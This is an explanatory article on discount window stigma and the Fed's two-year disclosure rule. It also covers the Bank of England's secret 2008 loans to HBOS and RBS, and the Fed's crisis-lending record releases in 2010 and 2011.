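Stigma has survived under the two-year rule. Some banks paid extra to avoid the discount window in 2007 and 2008, when they had good reason to think the Fed would never name them, and some were still paying extra in 2024. It is unclear whether the rule made banks more reluctant to borrow, because Congress applied it to all banks at once and much else changed after the crisis. A large borrower also can't count on two full years of anonymity, since outsiders can sometimes work out its name within days.

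### Putting a price on reluctance

Suppose the Fed's discount window charges 5.50 percent and a bank borrows overnight from a private lender at 5.63 percent. The bank has paid 13 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) extra to avoid the window. Economists call this premium "realized stigma". It measures only the minimum the bank would pay to avoid the window, since the bank might have been willing to pay 40 basis points. It also appears only when private rates are above the window's rate. At a private rate of 5.40 percent, the bank would have shown no realized stigma, however much it wanted to avoid the window.

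For the same reason, window borrowing and realized stigma can rise together. Armantier and colleagues imagine two banks, one with no stigma and one that would pay up to 10 basis points more to avoid the window. When private loans are cheaper than the window, neither bank uses it. If private rates rise to 5 basis points above the window's rate, the first bank borrows from the window and the second still borrows privately. Window borrowing and private borrowing above the window's rate did both increase in the second half of 2022, when some commentators took the rise in window borrowing as a sign that stigma was fading.

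*Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) used the Fed's loan auctions to measure stigma. A bank that bid in an auction could have borrowed the same amount from the Fed's discount window, for the same term and against the same collateral, so it had little reason except stigma to bid above the window's rate. Banks made 866 such bids, averaging 44 basis points above that rate.

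Beyhaghi and Gerlach (2023), in *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending*, looked at the loans instead of the bids. They found that 71 banks took auction loans at rates above the window's, but 56 of these also used the window before or after, and only 13 eligible banks avoided it throughout. By this measure, stigma existed but was less widespread than the bids suggest.

The auctions ended in 2010, so the study of 2014 to 2024 by Armantier and colleagues relies on federal funds, the unsecured overnight loans that banks take from each other and from a few other lenders. Since April 2014 the Fed has collected the rate and amount of each of these loans from all but the smallest banks. The table shows how much of the borrowing was at rates above the window's rate. "Small" means US banks with assets below $50 billion, though those below $5 billion did not have to report.

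| Period | Small US banks | All US banks | All banks, including foreign | Average premium (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 to March 10, 2020 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 22.5 |
| September 16 and 17, 2019 | 13.1% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 42.6 |
| March 11 to 31, 2020 | 43.1% | 38.0% | 28.1% | 6.0 |
| April 2020 to June 2022 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 15.2 |
| July 2022 to March 8, 2023 | 27.2% | 14.6% | 2.1% | 10.0 |
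| March 9 to May 31, 2023 | 34.8% | 12.0% | 1.7% | 21.7 |
| June 2023 to July 1, 2024 | 48.6% | 19.0% | 1.6% | 12.9 |

Realized stigma jumped and then fell away in September 2019, when cash suddenly became scarce in short-term lending markets, and again in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. But the later episode, which began eight months before the bank runs of March 2023, had not faded much a year after them, although markets had calmed. Armantier and colleagues call this persistence "unusual and perplexing", because in quiet times a bank should be able to borrow privately for less than the Fed charges.

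By the study's own figures, the small banks' premium was 13 basis points on $1.3 billion a day, which comes to about $1.7 million in extra interest over a year. Yet the study reports nearly $500 million for the year after First Republic failed in May 2023. The authors may have treated an annual rate as a daily one, since charging the full 13 basis points on each of the roughly 270 working days in the period would give about $460 million.

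The corrected premium of 13 basis points comes to about $180 on a $50 million overnight loan. A bank could pay that without fearing a run, simply because it mildly disliked using the window or its treasurer didn't want to explain the loan to the board. But the premium is only the minimum these banks were willing to pay to avoid the window, so some may have feared it much more than the premium suggests.

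### Did the disclosure rule make things worse?

According to Armantier and colleagues, banks that bought federal funds above the window's rate between 2014 and 2024 would have saved 10.1 percent of their interest payments by borrowing from the window instead. The equivalent figure for the 2007–08 crisis, from the earlier study, was 7.5 percent. The comparison can't show that disclosure caused the increase, even though Dodd-Frank came between the two periods.

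The two studies looked at different loans. The auction loans were very similar to window loans and secured by the same collateral, while federal funds loans are unsecured and usually last one night. The percentages also depend on the general level of interest rates, so a bank can look more stigmatised when it has paid a smaller premium. In March 2020 the window charged 0.25 percent after the Fed's cuts, and a premium of 6 basis points above that was 19 percent of the interest bill. In late 2023 the window charged 5.50 percent, and a premium of 13 basis points was 2.3 percent of the bill.

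The window's rate also changed in March 2020, when the Fed removed most of the penalty. Before that, private rates rarely rose above the window's rate. Since then, a modest rise in private rates has been enough to reveal a bank's reluctance to use the window. Some of the stigma visible after 2022 could therefore have existed before 2020 without showing. Ennis and Weinberg identified this difficulty in their model.

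The two-year rule also can't by itself explain when stigma appeared. It was in force throughout the period the later study covers, yet realized stigma was almost absent for most of the years up to 2022, and the premium appeared on two days in September 2019. The rule could still have made bankers more nervous in a crisis, when they have more to lose by being named.

Researchers cannot isolate the disclosure rule's effect because Congress exempted no similar banks from it. They would also have to separate it from other legacies of 2008, such as the fear of being called a "bailout recipient". People attached that label to discount window borrowers during the crisis and might have kept using it whatever the law said about publication. The evidence does show that two years of guaranteed secrecy is not enough to make all banks willing to borrow, and that the expectation of permanent secrecy was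 not enough in 2007 either.

### Is it really stigma?

Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, doubts that these premiums measure stigma. He points out that window loans, unlike federal funds loans, require collateral, so a bank may pay more for federal funds to avoid pledging assets. He also thinks the result comes from a few unusual transactions, since only 1.6 percent of federal funds borrowing in the year after the 2023 crisis cost more than borrowing from the window.

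His second point is weaker than it looks, because foreign banks do more than nine-tenths of the borrowing in this market and almost never paid above the window's rate that year. Among US banks, the share above that rate was 19 percent.

The point about collateral is harder to dismiss, but Armantier and colleagues anticipated it. They found that banks paying a premium during the 2023 turmoil could on average have borrowed 76 percent of the money from the window against collateral they had already pledged there. Those assets were not free for other uses anyway. A bank might still save its pledged collateral for a worse day, out of prudence rather than stigma. But the study also found rates above the window's in markets for secured loans, where saving collateral is a weaker explanation.

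More broadly, Scott complains that researchers have not thoroughly compared the window's terms with those of the alternatives, mainly loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders owned by their member banks. These lenders had about $463 billion in loans outstanding in early 2026, compared with $5.2 billion at the window in August. Their rates are usually lower, and they can offer longer loans and sometimes better collateral terms, so a bank may choose them over the Fed for reasons other than stigma. Low borrowing at the window is therefore not good evidence of stigma, but these better terms don't explain why some banks pay more for a loan than the Fed would charge.

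Scott argues that banks use the discount window when they need it, citing a rise in borrowing there from $4.6 billion on March 9, 2023 to $152 billion on March 15. But much of that borrowing was by First Republic, whose customers were already leaving.

### Do borrowers suffer for it?

If stigma rests on a real danger, banks that use the window should suffer some harm. Beyhaghi and Gerlach looked for such harm in the Fed's confidential records of 42,726 loans between 2003 and 2019. They compared each listed borrower's share price with the price predicted from the wider market's movement, and found no general fall after a loan. During the financial crisis, borrowers' shares gained about 1 percent over three days, perhaps because investors could see that the banks were paying their bills but not where the money came from.

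These loans were secret, and investors who didn't know that a bank had borrowed had no reason to mark down its shares. The study is therefore better evidence that the Fed kept the names secret than that disclosing them is harmless. The results were similar when Beyhaghi and Gerlach left out the years from 2010 onward. That suggests the promise of later publication did not make investors react when the loan was made, but it does not show how banks felt about the promise.

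They also tested whether bank examiners punish banks for borrowing. The Fed and state regulators take turns examining state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and only the Fed has full records of discount window loans. If Fed examiners held a loan against a bank, its ratings should have dropped more often in the Fed's turn, but they did not. At the Richmond Fed, fewer than 1 percent of examination reports on borrowing banks mentioned the borrowing.

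Beyhaghi and Gerlach suggest that secrecy may keep stigma alive because banks can't see that earlier borrowers came to no harm, and so never learn that their fear is exaggerated. This argument favours more disclosure. It also implies that the delayed releases should have been reducing stigma since 2012, because they let any banker look up who borrowed two years earlier and check what became of them. Judging by the premiums of 2022 to 2024, few small banks seem to have been much reassured, though they may not have checked the records.

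The studies disagree about what a banker would learn. Beyhaghi and Gerlach found that window borrowers defaulted about three times as often as other banks with similar finances. Armantier and colleagues found nearly the reverse for 2014 to 2024, when 0.4 percent of window borrowers failed, against 0.7 percent of all banks and 2.4 percent of those that had paid a premium to avoid the window. Both results may be right, because Beyhaghi and Gerlach's earlier period includes the financial crisis and only they adjusted for the banks' visible condition. If the recent pattern holds, though, investors should worry more about a bank that pays to avoid the window than about one that borrows from it.

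### Two facilities with the same secrecy

During the bank runs of 2023, the Fed lent through both the discount window and the new Bank Term Funding Program. A bank that borrowed from either that March could expect its borrowing to stay secret for about two years. If stigma depended only on when names are disclosed, investors should have treated the two groups of borrowers alike.

*Does the Stock Market Stigmatize Banks that Borrow from the Fed?* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar, 2026) studied listed banks that took their first loan from either facility between March 8 and March 31, 2023. According to EconoTimes' *New York Fed study finds bank borrowing stigma differs by facility* (2026), 33 banks borrowed for the first time at the window and 34 at the new programme, with ten banks in both groups, and the paper compared them with 207 banks that used neither.

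The study measured how closely a bank's daily returns moved with groups of shares chosen to reflect four weaknesses: uninsured deposits, unrealised losses on securities, low cash and thin capital. When a bank's shares move more closely with the uninsured-deposits group, for example, investors are treating the bank more like one whose depositors might run.

Four to seven trading days after the loan, this sensitivity rose for both uninsured deposits and capital among the 23 banks that used only the window. There was no detectable change among the 24 banks that used only the new programme. This difference is consistent with the idea that the stigma is specific to the window and that a facility without a history can avoid it.

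This result is weak, however. The difference between the two facilities was not statistically decisive, the groups were small, and the study covered only seven trading days on either side of each loan. The programme also offered better terms, so a bank that went to the window instead may have run out of the securities that the programme accepted. A year earlier, *Calming the Panic* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), by the same three authors, had instead found that window loans had no effect on how investors saw a bank's risk, while the announcement of the new programme calmed investors even before banks used it.

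It is also unclear why investors would react to a loan they weren't supposed to know about. They may have guessed that the bank had borrowed, or they may equally have noticed the trouble that drove it to borrow, which would have made them warier even without a loan. Not everyone thought the new programme was free of stigma. Bank Director quoted an analyst who thought some finance chiefs might be put off by memories of the 2008 bailout, whose rules changed after banks had joined.

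### Can stigma be cured once it has formed?

Laboratory games avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter controls who knows what. Armantier and Holt's game has banks and investors. A bank that needs cash can borrow from the discount window at a low cost or from another source at a higher one. Investors may detect a window loan, and they then decide whether to fund the bank. A bank that loses its funding loses its revenue for the next period. If investors drop every bank they detect, borrowing at the window pays only when

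c − dw > θ(n)k

Here c is the cost of the other source, dw is the cost of the window, k is the revenue at risk, and θ(n) is the chance of detection when n banks use the window. Suppose using the window saves a bank 2 but puts revenue of 20 at risk. The bank should use the window only if the chance of detection is below 10 percent. Detection gets harder as more banks borrow, so the chance might be 30 percent for a lone borrower but 5 percent for one among many. Each bank then does best by copying the others, so the banks can settle into all using the window or all avoiding it.

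Armantier and Holt's 2020 experiments found that requiring banks to borrow at random times prevented stigma from forming. In *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?* (2024), they tested whether the same policy works on a window that is already stigmatized. They ran three experiments, each with six groups of twelve paid participants. The rules encouraged stigma for the first 15 rounds. For the next 15, the experimenters applied a cure that, in theory, would eventually end it.

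The stigma persisted even when banks were required to borrow at random. No more than half of the banks used the window in the final three rounds, compared with over three-quarters when the same policy was in place from the start. Doubling the frequency of required borrowing helped, but not enough to remove the stigma. In the most extreme version, the window was free, so a bank that needed cash did better by using it whatever the other banks did. Fewer than 70 percent used it.

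None of these games disclosed names after a delay, so they don't test the two-year rule directly. The participants were also not bank treasurers, and they played for only about $26. Still, a delay works by lowering the chance of immediate detection, which was ineffective by itself in the 2020 experiments. And if habit can keep people away from a free loan, changing the disclosure law might not bring banks back to a window they learned to avoid decades ago.

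The Fed had a similar experience in March 2020. On March 15 it removed the window's penalty rate, and two days later the eight largest US banks announced that they had all borrowed to "break the stigma". On March 20, other US banks were still buying most of their federal funds at rates above the window's, according to Armantier and colleagues. That premium shrank to almost nothing over the following months, but other emergency measures were calming markets at the same time.

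### How a name gets out early

A two-year delay protects borrowers less if outsiders can discover a loan in the first week. The Fed's weekly H.4.1 release used to show how much each Reserve Bank had lent. Starting with the release dated March 19, 2020, the Fed made borrowers harder to trace by merging these figures into a broader line that also covers its securities, a change Truth in Accounting (2020) noticed at the time.

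Steven Kelly, who studies financial crises at Yale, argues that the combined line hides little. In the Macro Musings podcast episode *Steven Kelly on the Financial Stability Implications of the Discount Window*, he explains that outsiders can estimate how the Fed spreads its securities across the Reserve Banks, then subtract those securities from the combined line to see what is left.

Suppose the Cleveland Fed holds 5 percent of the securities and the Fed's total holdings fall by $20 billion in a week. Cleveland's figure should fall by $1 billion. If it rises by $9 billion instead, someone in the district has probably borrowed about $10 billion. Very few banks there are big enough to borrow that much, and most people would think of PNC first. Bill Demchak, who runs PNC, has said that a loan to his bank would show up in the regional figures immediately.

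The calculation is easiest when the Fed is not buying bonds, because securities then barely affect the figures. It was not buying bonds in March 2023, and the Wall Street Journal published a chart of borrowing by district in the week that Silicon Valley Bank failed. The large increases were in San Francisco and New York, where readers already knew which banks were in trouble. Kelly asks what would have happened if borrowing in the Dallas district had jumped by $10 billion while investors were worrying about Charles Schwab, the brokerage and banking group based there.

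In a journal article on the same subject, Kelly concludes that the weekly figures undermine the Fed's other efforts to reduce stigma. He thinks they also defeat the compromise in Dodd-Frank, since a large regional bank gets a few days of secrecy instead of the two years Congress intended. He proposes combining more of the regional lines, which he thinks the Fed can do while still publishing the weekly balance sheet that the law requires.

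Beyhaghi and Gerlach tested whether investors act on these clues. They looked at weeks of unusually high lending in a district between 2003 and 2019, when the Fed mostly still published the district totals openly. Share prices of banks in the district didn't react, even in districts with only a few very large banks. This makes it unlikely that the H.4.1 routinely exposes borrowers. The result is less reassuring about the case that worries Kelly, a $10 billion loan in the middle of a panic, because an average over many weeks can hide a single disastrous one. And Demchak's remark shows that the figures can deter a bank from borrowing even if investors never use them.

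Borrowers may also have to disclose the loans themselves before the two years are up. The two-year rule governs what the Fed publishes, but US securities rules still require listed companies to describe material changes in their funding in their quarterly reports. A bank that borrows overnight and repays before the quarter ends usually won't show the loan on its balance sheet, but one that still owes a large sum on the last day has little choice but to disclose it. First Republic owed the Fed $63.5 billion on March 31, 2023, and told investors so on April 24. A bank that tries to sell new shares in a crisis may also have to disclose its borrowing, because it must not mislead buyers by leaving out important facts about its condition.

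Banks without public investors have less reason to worry about stigma. ABA Banking Journal (2024) examined the 102 banks that used the window more than five times a year on average between 2010 and 2022, and found that 73 had never raised money by selling shares or bonds in the capital markets. The article says these banks very likely care less about stigma. They may also have fewer other places to borrow.

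Gorton, Ross and Ross report in *Where Collateral Sleeps* that most banks do not reveal that they have pledged collateral to the Fed in advance, and that those that do tend to be riskier. Risky banks probably accept some stigma because they gain more from showing depositors that they could survive a run. Disclosure can therefore help a bank when it reveals the ability to borrow rather than an actual loan.

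### Should Congress change the delay?

Stanley Fischer, while vice chair of the Fed, and Bill Nelson, a former Fed economist now at a banking trade group, both blamed the disclosure rule for some of the stigma. Fischer listed the failure to solve the stigma problem first among three weaknesses in the crisis-fighting arrangements that followed 2008. Nelson told Congress in 2024 that discount window borrowers are no longer anonymous, a complaint former chairman Ben Bernanke had also made. Kelly agrees that disclosure has proved stigmatising even with a two-year delay.

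Repealing all of section 11(s) could backfire, because the Fed would also lose its exemption from freedom of information requests. A reporter could then request the names of last month's borrowers and cite the Second Circuit's ruling for Bloomberg. To restore the old secrecy, Congress would have to keep the exemption and delete the disclosure date. That would return banks to roughly the position they were in before the court case, when many avoided the discount window anyway.

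Lengthening the delay would be a smaller step, and how much it would achieve depends on what bankers fear. Suppose a window loan would save a bank $100,000. The bank sees a 10 percent chance that outsiders will identify it within a week, which would cost it $2 million in lost business, and it expects publication two years later to cost it $20,000 in embarrassment. The expected cost is $220,000, so it doesn't borrow. Extending the delay to five years might remove the $20,000, but the remaining $200,000 would still deter the bank. If the Fed instead blurred the weekly figures enough to cut the chance of early detection to 2 percent, the expected cost would fall to $60,000 and the bank would borrow. A longer delay would be the better remedy if early detection were less likely and bankers feared the eventual headline more.

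Others blame supervisors. In *For the Fed discount window, destigmatisation starts at home*, Nelson (2024) argued that US supervisors must change their approach if they want banks to use central bank loans. Nelson's trade group quoted a bank treasurer who was told on starting the job that borrowing from the window would lead to two phone calls, one from the New York Fed to the chief executive and one from human resources telling the treasurer to clear out the desk. The alternating examinations give no sign that Fed examiners punish borrowing, but a story like this can deter a treasurer even if it isn't true.

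Supervisors also influence what banks plan for. Kelly points out that banks had pledged about $3 trillion of collateral at the discount window by 2024, but regulators did not count it when testing whether a bank could meet withdrawals. This gives banks less reason to prepare to borrow, which adds to what Schulhofer-Wohl calls anticipatory stigma. In June 2026 the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, suggested counting some borrowing capacity but conceded that the stigma problem remained unsolved (Ni 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*).

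The Fed has less room to reform the price of its loans. It has already removed most of the penalty, and if it lent below the market rate, banks could lend the money on at a profit. Changing the design of its lending facilities may offer more room. In *Discount Window Stigma*, McLaughlin (2024) used the delayed loan records to show that the Fed has sometimes used secondary credit, the window's programme for weaker banks, to support a bank's recovery or closure. She wants loans to sound banks separated more clearly from loans to failing banks like First Republic, so that the two groups do not share a facility.

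Congress has shown more interest in these questions than in the disclosure date. The House passed the Bringing the Discount Window into the 21st Century Act on February 9, 2026, and the bill needs the Senate's approval to become law. Under the House proposal that Kelly described in 2024, the Fed would study the window's shortcomings and produce a plan to fix them. Such a bill would leave the two-year rule unchanged, although the Fed could use the study to ask for a different one. Senator Mark Warner has favoured making banks use the window at random, which is close to the policy that Armantier and Holt tested. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Jefferson* that the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, described the Fed's own modernisation programme in September 2026, including closer coordination with the Federal Home Loan Banks.

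## How did the Bank of England decide when to reveal its secret loans?

The Bank of England revealed its 2008 loans to two large British banks once it judged that the news would no longer disturb the financial system. By then the banks had repaid the loans ten months earlier. The Bank chose the date, November 24, 2009, partly because a public auditor's report was due ten days later. This approach, condition-based disclosure, is the main alternative to the fixed lag that Congress chose. The public learned the banks' names sooner than it would have under the American rule, but the officials who decided when to disclose them had their own reasons for keeping the loans secret.

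### The loans

HBOS, Britain's largest mortgage lender, depended on money markets that nearly closed when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. Within days, HBOS agreed to a takeover by Lloyds TSB. Customers kept withdrawing money, and on September 27 HBOS warned Lloyds's chairman that it might not open the following Monday. The Bank of England began lending to HBOS on October 1 and to the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) on October 7. The two banks' borrowing peaked at £61.6 billion on October 17, according to the Chancellor's statement in Hansard's *Indemnity to Bank of England* (2009). RBS finished repaying in December and HBOS on January 16, 2009.

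In *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, Plenderleith (2012) thinks it very probable that HBOS would have closed within days without the loans, and that RBS would have followed when its dollar funding ran out. The Bank of England got all its money back.

Apart from lending some dollars to RBS, the Bank used collateral swaps instead of lending cash. HBOS, for example, handed over mortgages it could not sell and received Treasury bills, short-term government debt that it could easily turn into cash. The haircut was about 43 percent, so mortgages worth £100 brought in about £57 of bills.

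### How the Bank kept them hidden

The swaps were not on the Bank's balance sheet, so they did not appear in the Bank Return, its weekly published accounts. A cash loan would have appeared there, as the 2007 loan to Northern Rock did. After the disclosure, Money Moves Markets' *Why the RBS / HBOS rescue loans stayed secret* (2009) guessed that the loans had been in the Bank Return all along, under "other assets", which rose from £21 billion to £170 billion in six weeks. Plenderleith had full access to the Bank's records and is the better authority on the swaps. The guess may still be right about the dollar loans, which took a different form.

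Traders could have noticed that HBOS and RBS suddenly had a large number of Treasury bills. But since April 2008 the Bank's Special Liquidity Scheme had let banks in general swap assets for the same kind of bills, so a trader offered one by HBOS could not tell whether it came from the scheme or from a secret loan. On October 8 the government also announced a plan to put capital into the banking system, which was another possible explanation for any change in how the two banks were funding themselves.

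The Bank also had to keep the loans out of other public records. It held the mortgages through a trust, which avoided an entry in the public register of companies' debts. Both banks had repaid by the end of the Bank's financial year in February 2009, so its annual report did not have to show any collateral. The report included the income from the loans without identifying it.

### Who knew

The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, authorised the lending. From October 14 the Treasury also promised to cover losses on any further loans to the two banks, a commitment that peaked at £18.1 billion. The Treasury normally tells Parliament about such a promise before making it. If the matter is too sensitive to announce, the Chancellor can instead tell the chairs of the Treasury Committee and the Public Accounts Committee in confidence. The National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across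 the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009) reported that the Treasury had judged that telling even the chairs would be against the public interest.

The Treasury Committee found that the Treasury had broken its own guidelines (UK Parliament, *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say*, 2010). The Public Accounts Committee called the omission a breach of long-established procedure (UK Parliament, *Report on maintaining stability across the banking system released*, 2010). In a later case about the Lloyds takeover, the High Court (2019) said that not informing the Treasury Committee's chair showed "a desire to preserve secrecy for its own sake".

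Few people at the Bank knew either. The governor consulted a small committee of the governing board. Some members of the committee that sets interest rates did not know about the loans when they voted that autumn. The external auditors learned of the loans in February 2009 and the board's audit committee in May, but the board as a whole heard only when the public did.

Plenderleith defends most of this. Several board members also sat on the boards of other financial institutions, which gave them a conflict of interest. The interest-rate committee's first meeting after the lending began was on the day the government announced its plan to recapitalise the banks, so its members already knew that the system was in serious trouble. He concludes that the Bank was right to keep the loans secret and says nobody he interviewed disagreed. That agreement is weak evidence, since the Bank's own board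 commissioned the review and many of the people he interviewed had taken part in the events. His finding that the Bank kept proper records, which were needed to judge the decisions afterwards, is more reliable because he could check the files himself.

### Why November 2009?

Darling told Parliament on November 25, 2009, that the Bank had believed any leak in 2008 would seriously endanger the whole financial system, and that he had agreed. By the time he spoke, markets had improved considerably. Lloyds, which had taken over HBOS, had also recently published the total official support it was receiving, and markets had stayed calm.

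Plenderleith sets out two conditions for safe disclosure. The borrower should have found a credible and more permanent way to survive without the loan, and the financial system should be steady enough to absorb the news.

Officials have a lot of room to interpret these conditions. In the same month as the disclosure, the government agreed to buy up to another £39 billion of shares in RBS and Lloyds. A cautious official could have said that RBS still had no lasting way to survive, while another could have said that the government's money provided one.

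Plenderleith lists several occasions between February and May 2009 when the Bank could have disclosed the loans, including the start of a new legal regime for failing banks and the European Commission's approval of the government's rescue measures. The Bank considered disclosure in September and again in October but could not be confident that it would do no harm. It had no regular schedule for reviewing whether to disclose.

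The Bank then faced an outside deadline, because the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, planned to describe the loans in a report on December 4. Plenderleith says the Bank announced the loans partly for this reason and partly because it believed that new arrangements for RBS and Lloyds, announced on November 3, had lowered the risk. No one can know how long the Bank would have waited without the auditors' report.

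The announcement had little effect on financial markets, and Plenderleith takes this as support for the Bank's judgement. It does show that the Bank had waited long enough by November, but disclosure in April might also have been safe. Prospect's *Mervyn turns a tidy profit* (2009) suggests another possible reason for the calm, which is that people who knew London's money markets were not surprised, although one MP called the affair "a shocking cover-up".

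### What Lloyds shareholders were not told

Lloyds shareholders voted on the takeover of HBOS on November 19, 2008. HBOS's emergency borrowing had peaked at £25.4 billion six days earlier. Lloyds's directors knew about the loans, but the circular they sent to shareholders did not mention them. The takeover won 96 percent of the votes cast. When the loans became public a year later, the Conservative MP Michael Fallon complained that these shareholders had been "kept in the dark", according to City AM's *Bank gave secret 62bn loan to HBOS and RBS*.

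About 5,800 shareholders sued Lloyds's former chairman and four other directors for some £385 million. According to the judge's summary, the High Court's *Sharp and Others v Blank and Others* (2019), the directors should have disclosed that the emergency facility existed, but the shareholders got nothing because disclosure would not have changed the vote.

On the omission, the judge pointed to the circular's claim that HBOS's cash management had allowed it to get through periods of stress. HBOS had got through this one only with special help from the Bank of England. The circular could have said that HBOS relied partly on bilateral, fully collateralised facilities from the Bank, and it did not need to give the amount or use the word "emergency". Lloyds should also have disclosed that it was providing HBOS with a facility of up to £10 billion.

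HBOS had also borrowed from the Federal Reserve, up to $17.9 billion through the Term Auction Facility and up to $12 billion from the discount window. The judge held that the circular did not have to mention those loans because many British banks were using the same facilities and some borrowed more.

The judge did not think the directors had deliberately concealed anything. They had never properly considered whether to disclose the emergency loans, and they had not told their solicitors about them, probably because they believed the loans had to stay confidential. But the Chancellor said in November 2009 that the decision had been up to Lloyds's board, and the judge found that officials would have influenced the wording of a disclosure but would not have prevented it. The directors therefore seem to have stayed silent because of the Bank's secrecy, although the authorities had not meant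 to silence them.

On the question of loss, the shareholders argued that disclosure would have caused HBOS to collapse before the takeover could go ahead. They cited earlier cases, including Northern Rock, in which a run had followed news of central bank support. The judge thought HBOS was different because deposit insurance by then fully covered 97 percent of depositors, everyone knew that HBOS was in difficulty, and the takeover gave it a future. Lloyds would also have worded the disclosure carefully, whereas the news about Northern Rock had leaked. When newspapers reported the £10 billion facility soon after the circular came out, neither bank's shares moved much. Experts on both sides put the largest likely fall in HBOS's share price at 15 percent.

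To overturn the vote, shareholders would have had to switch about 1.4 billion votes because of some temporary funding arrangements. The 13 shareholders who gave evidence did not persuade the judge that this was a realistic prospect.

The Bank could reasonably have feared disclosure in 2008 even if the judge was right that it would probably not have caused a run. A civil court decides what would probably have happened. If mentioning the loans had a 20 percent chance of starting a run on HBOS and then on other banks, a judge would correctly find that it probably would not have done so, but a central bank could still reasonably refuse to take the risk. The judge was also considering a mild sentence in a document of nearly 300 pages, published with the authorities' help. An announcement that HBOS had borrowed £25 billion would have been much riskier.

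The judge also did not decide whether the Bank's need for secrecy reduced what the directors owed their shareholders, because the directors did not argue that it did. He thought there might well be such an argument, since shareholders also lose if the financial system collapses.

### The rules now

The Bank still needs the Treasury's permission to make an emergency loan outside its published facilities. HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on financial crisis management* (2025), which governs how the two work together, also lets the Treasury order such a loan in some circumstances, for example to a bank that the Bank of England considers insolvent.

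If the Treasury orders support that has to stay secret, the Chancellor must immediately tell the chairs of the Treasury Committee and the Public Accounts Committee in confidence. The government publishes the order when the Treasury, after consulting the Bank, decides that secrecy is no longer needed, and the memorandum sets no deadline for publication.

That rule would not have covered the 2008 loans, which the Bank proposed and the Chancellor only authorised. Plenderleith describes a separate arrangement, made after the 2009 disclosure, for loans on which the Treasury promises to cover the Bank's losses. The Chancellor briefs the same two chairs orally at the time of the loan, then discusses with the governor every three months whether to make it public. Plenderleith recommended a similar quarterly review inside the Bank for loans without such a promise. The 2025 memorandum does not mention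 quarterly reviews. It gives ministers a general duty to keep Parliament informed during a crisis, but does not explicitly require them to tell the chairs about a loan that the Treasury has neither ordered nor guaranteed, such as the first two weeks of lending to HBOS.

A listed bank that borrows normally has its own duty to publish information that would move its share price. *Disclosure Requirements*, a chapter of the UK's market abuse rules, allows a bank to delay announcing that it needs a central bank loan if publication would threaten financial stability and certain other conditions are met. The bank must notify the markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in writing, under the FCA's *Notification of intention to delay the disclosure of inside information*. The option to delay helps a bank in HBOS's position, but it does not settle what the directors of a bank like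 Lloyds must tell shareholders before a vote.

Other changes have made it easier to keep loans secret. The Banking Act of 2009 ended the Bank's duty to publish the weekly Bank Return and the need to register its claims on a borrower's assets. The Bank also no longer has to disclose the value of the collateral it holds in its annual report. Outsiders now have fewer ways to discover a loan by accident, so more depends on whether the Chancellor tells the two committee chairs.

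### A condition compared with a date

Congress fixed the Fed's disclosure dates in advance, and the Fed's Chair can make them earlier but not later. In Britain, the Treasury and the Bank of England decide case by case, so they can wait for a panic to end or publish early. Under the rule that Congress later adopted, a discount window loan made in October 2008 would have stayed secret until December 31, 2010, 13 months after the Bank of England named HBOS and RBS as borrowers.

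However, this is only one case, and the auditors were involved in it. The public knows only about the secret loans that officials have revealed, so it cannot judge how long such loans usually stay hidden. Anyone can notice if the Fed misses a publication date, but only a small circle can object to a delay in revealing a secret British loan, because nobody else knows the loan exists.

The British approach is also easier to abuse. The officials who decide whether the news is dangerous may be the same people it would embarrass. If the Bank misjudged a borrower and lost £5 billion, news of the loss would unsettle markets more than news of a loan repaid in full, so officials would have a stronger case for secrecy after a worse mistake. Ministers could also time a disclosure for political reasons, by holding it back until after an election or revealing a loan that the previous government had authorised.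 The quarterly reviews force officials to reconsider disclosure, but the same officials still make the decision.

The American rule gives officials less room, apart from the Fed's power to keep an emergency facility open.

A country that waits for the right conditions may also be forced to disclose earlier by another country's disclosures. The Bank had obtained dollars for RBS through four currency swaps with the Fed. The Fed revealed these swaps on December 1, 2010, when it published the details of its crisis lending, as the Bank of England's *Federal Reserve Bank Swap Line Disclosure* (2010) acknowledged. By then the Bank had already named RBS. If it had still been waiting, the swaps would not have identified the borrower, but they would have prompted people to ask who needed the dollars.

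Under either approach, Lloyds's shareholders would not have learned of the first loan to HBOS in time, because they voted only seven weeks after it. Only their own directors could have told them before the vote.

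## What did the public learn late, and what did the delay cost?

Americans learned which firms had borrowed from the Federal Reserve in the 2008 crisis when it released two large sets of records, in December 2010 and March 2011. By then Congress had rewritten the country's financial laws without knowing the names, and investors had traded the borrowers' shares for two years. The records still let auditors, researchers and reporters check what the Fed had done. The releases also led to a public dispute between the Fed and Bloomberg, much of it about how to add up the loans.

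### The two releases

The first release came on December 1, 2010, the date set by the Dodd-Frank Act, when the Federal Reserve (2010) posted details of more than 21,000 transactions on its website. The transactions dated from December 2007 to July 2010 and covered the section 13(3) facilities, the Term Auction Facility, the help for Bear Stearns and AIG, the dollars supplied to foreign central banks, and the Fed's purchases of mortgage securities. *Federal Reserve Lending Disclosure* (Baxter and Alvarez, 2011), testimony by two of the Fed's lawyers, explains that the Fed provided spreadsheets that anyone could search and sort. The spreadsheets gave each loan's borrower, amount, date and interest rate, along with information about the collateral.

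The second release, which Bloomberg and Fox had won in court, covered ordinary discount window loans between August 8, 2007 and March 1, 2010. On March 31, 2011, the Fed handed over a CD with nearly 900 PDF files of internal documents, about 29,000 pages in all (PBS NewsHour, *New Records Reveal Extent of Fed's Reach During Financial Crisis*, 2011). The Fed had removed whatever it thought the requesters had not asked for. At a hearing that June, the subcommittee's chairman, Ron Paul, complained that 81 percent of one 327-page document was missing (House Committee on Financial Services, *Federal Reserve Lending Disclosure*, 2011).

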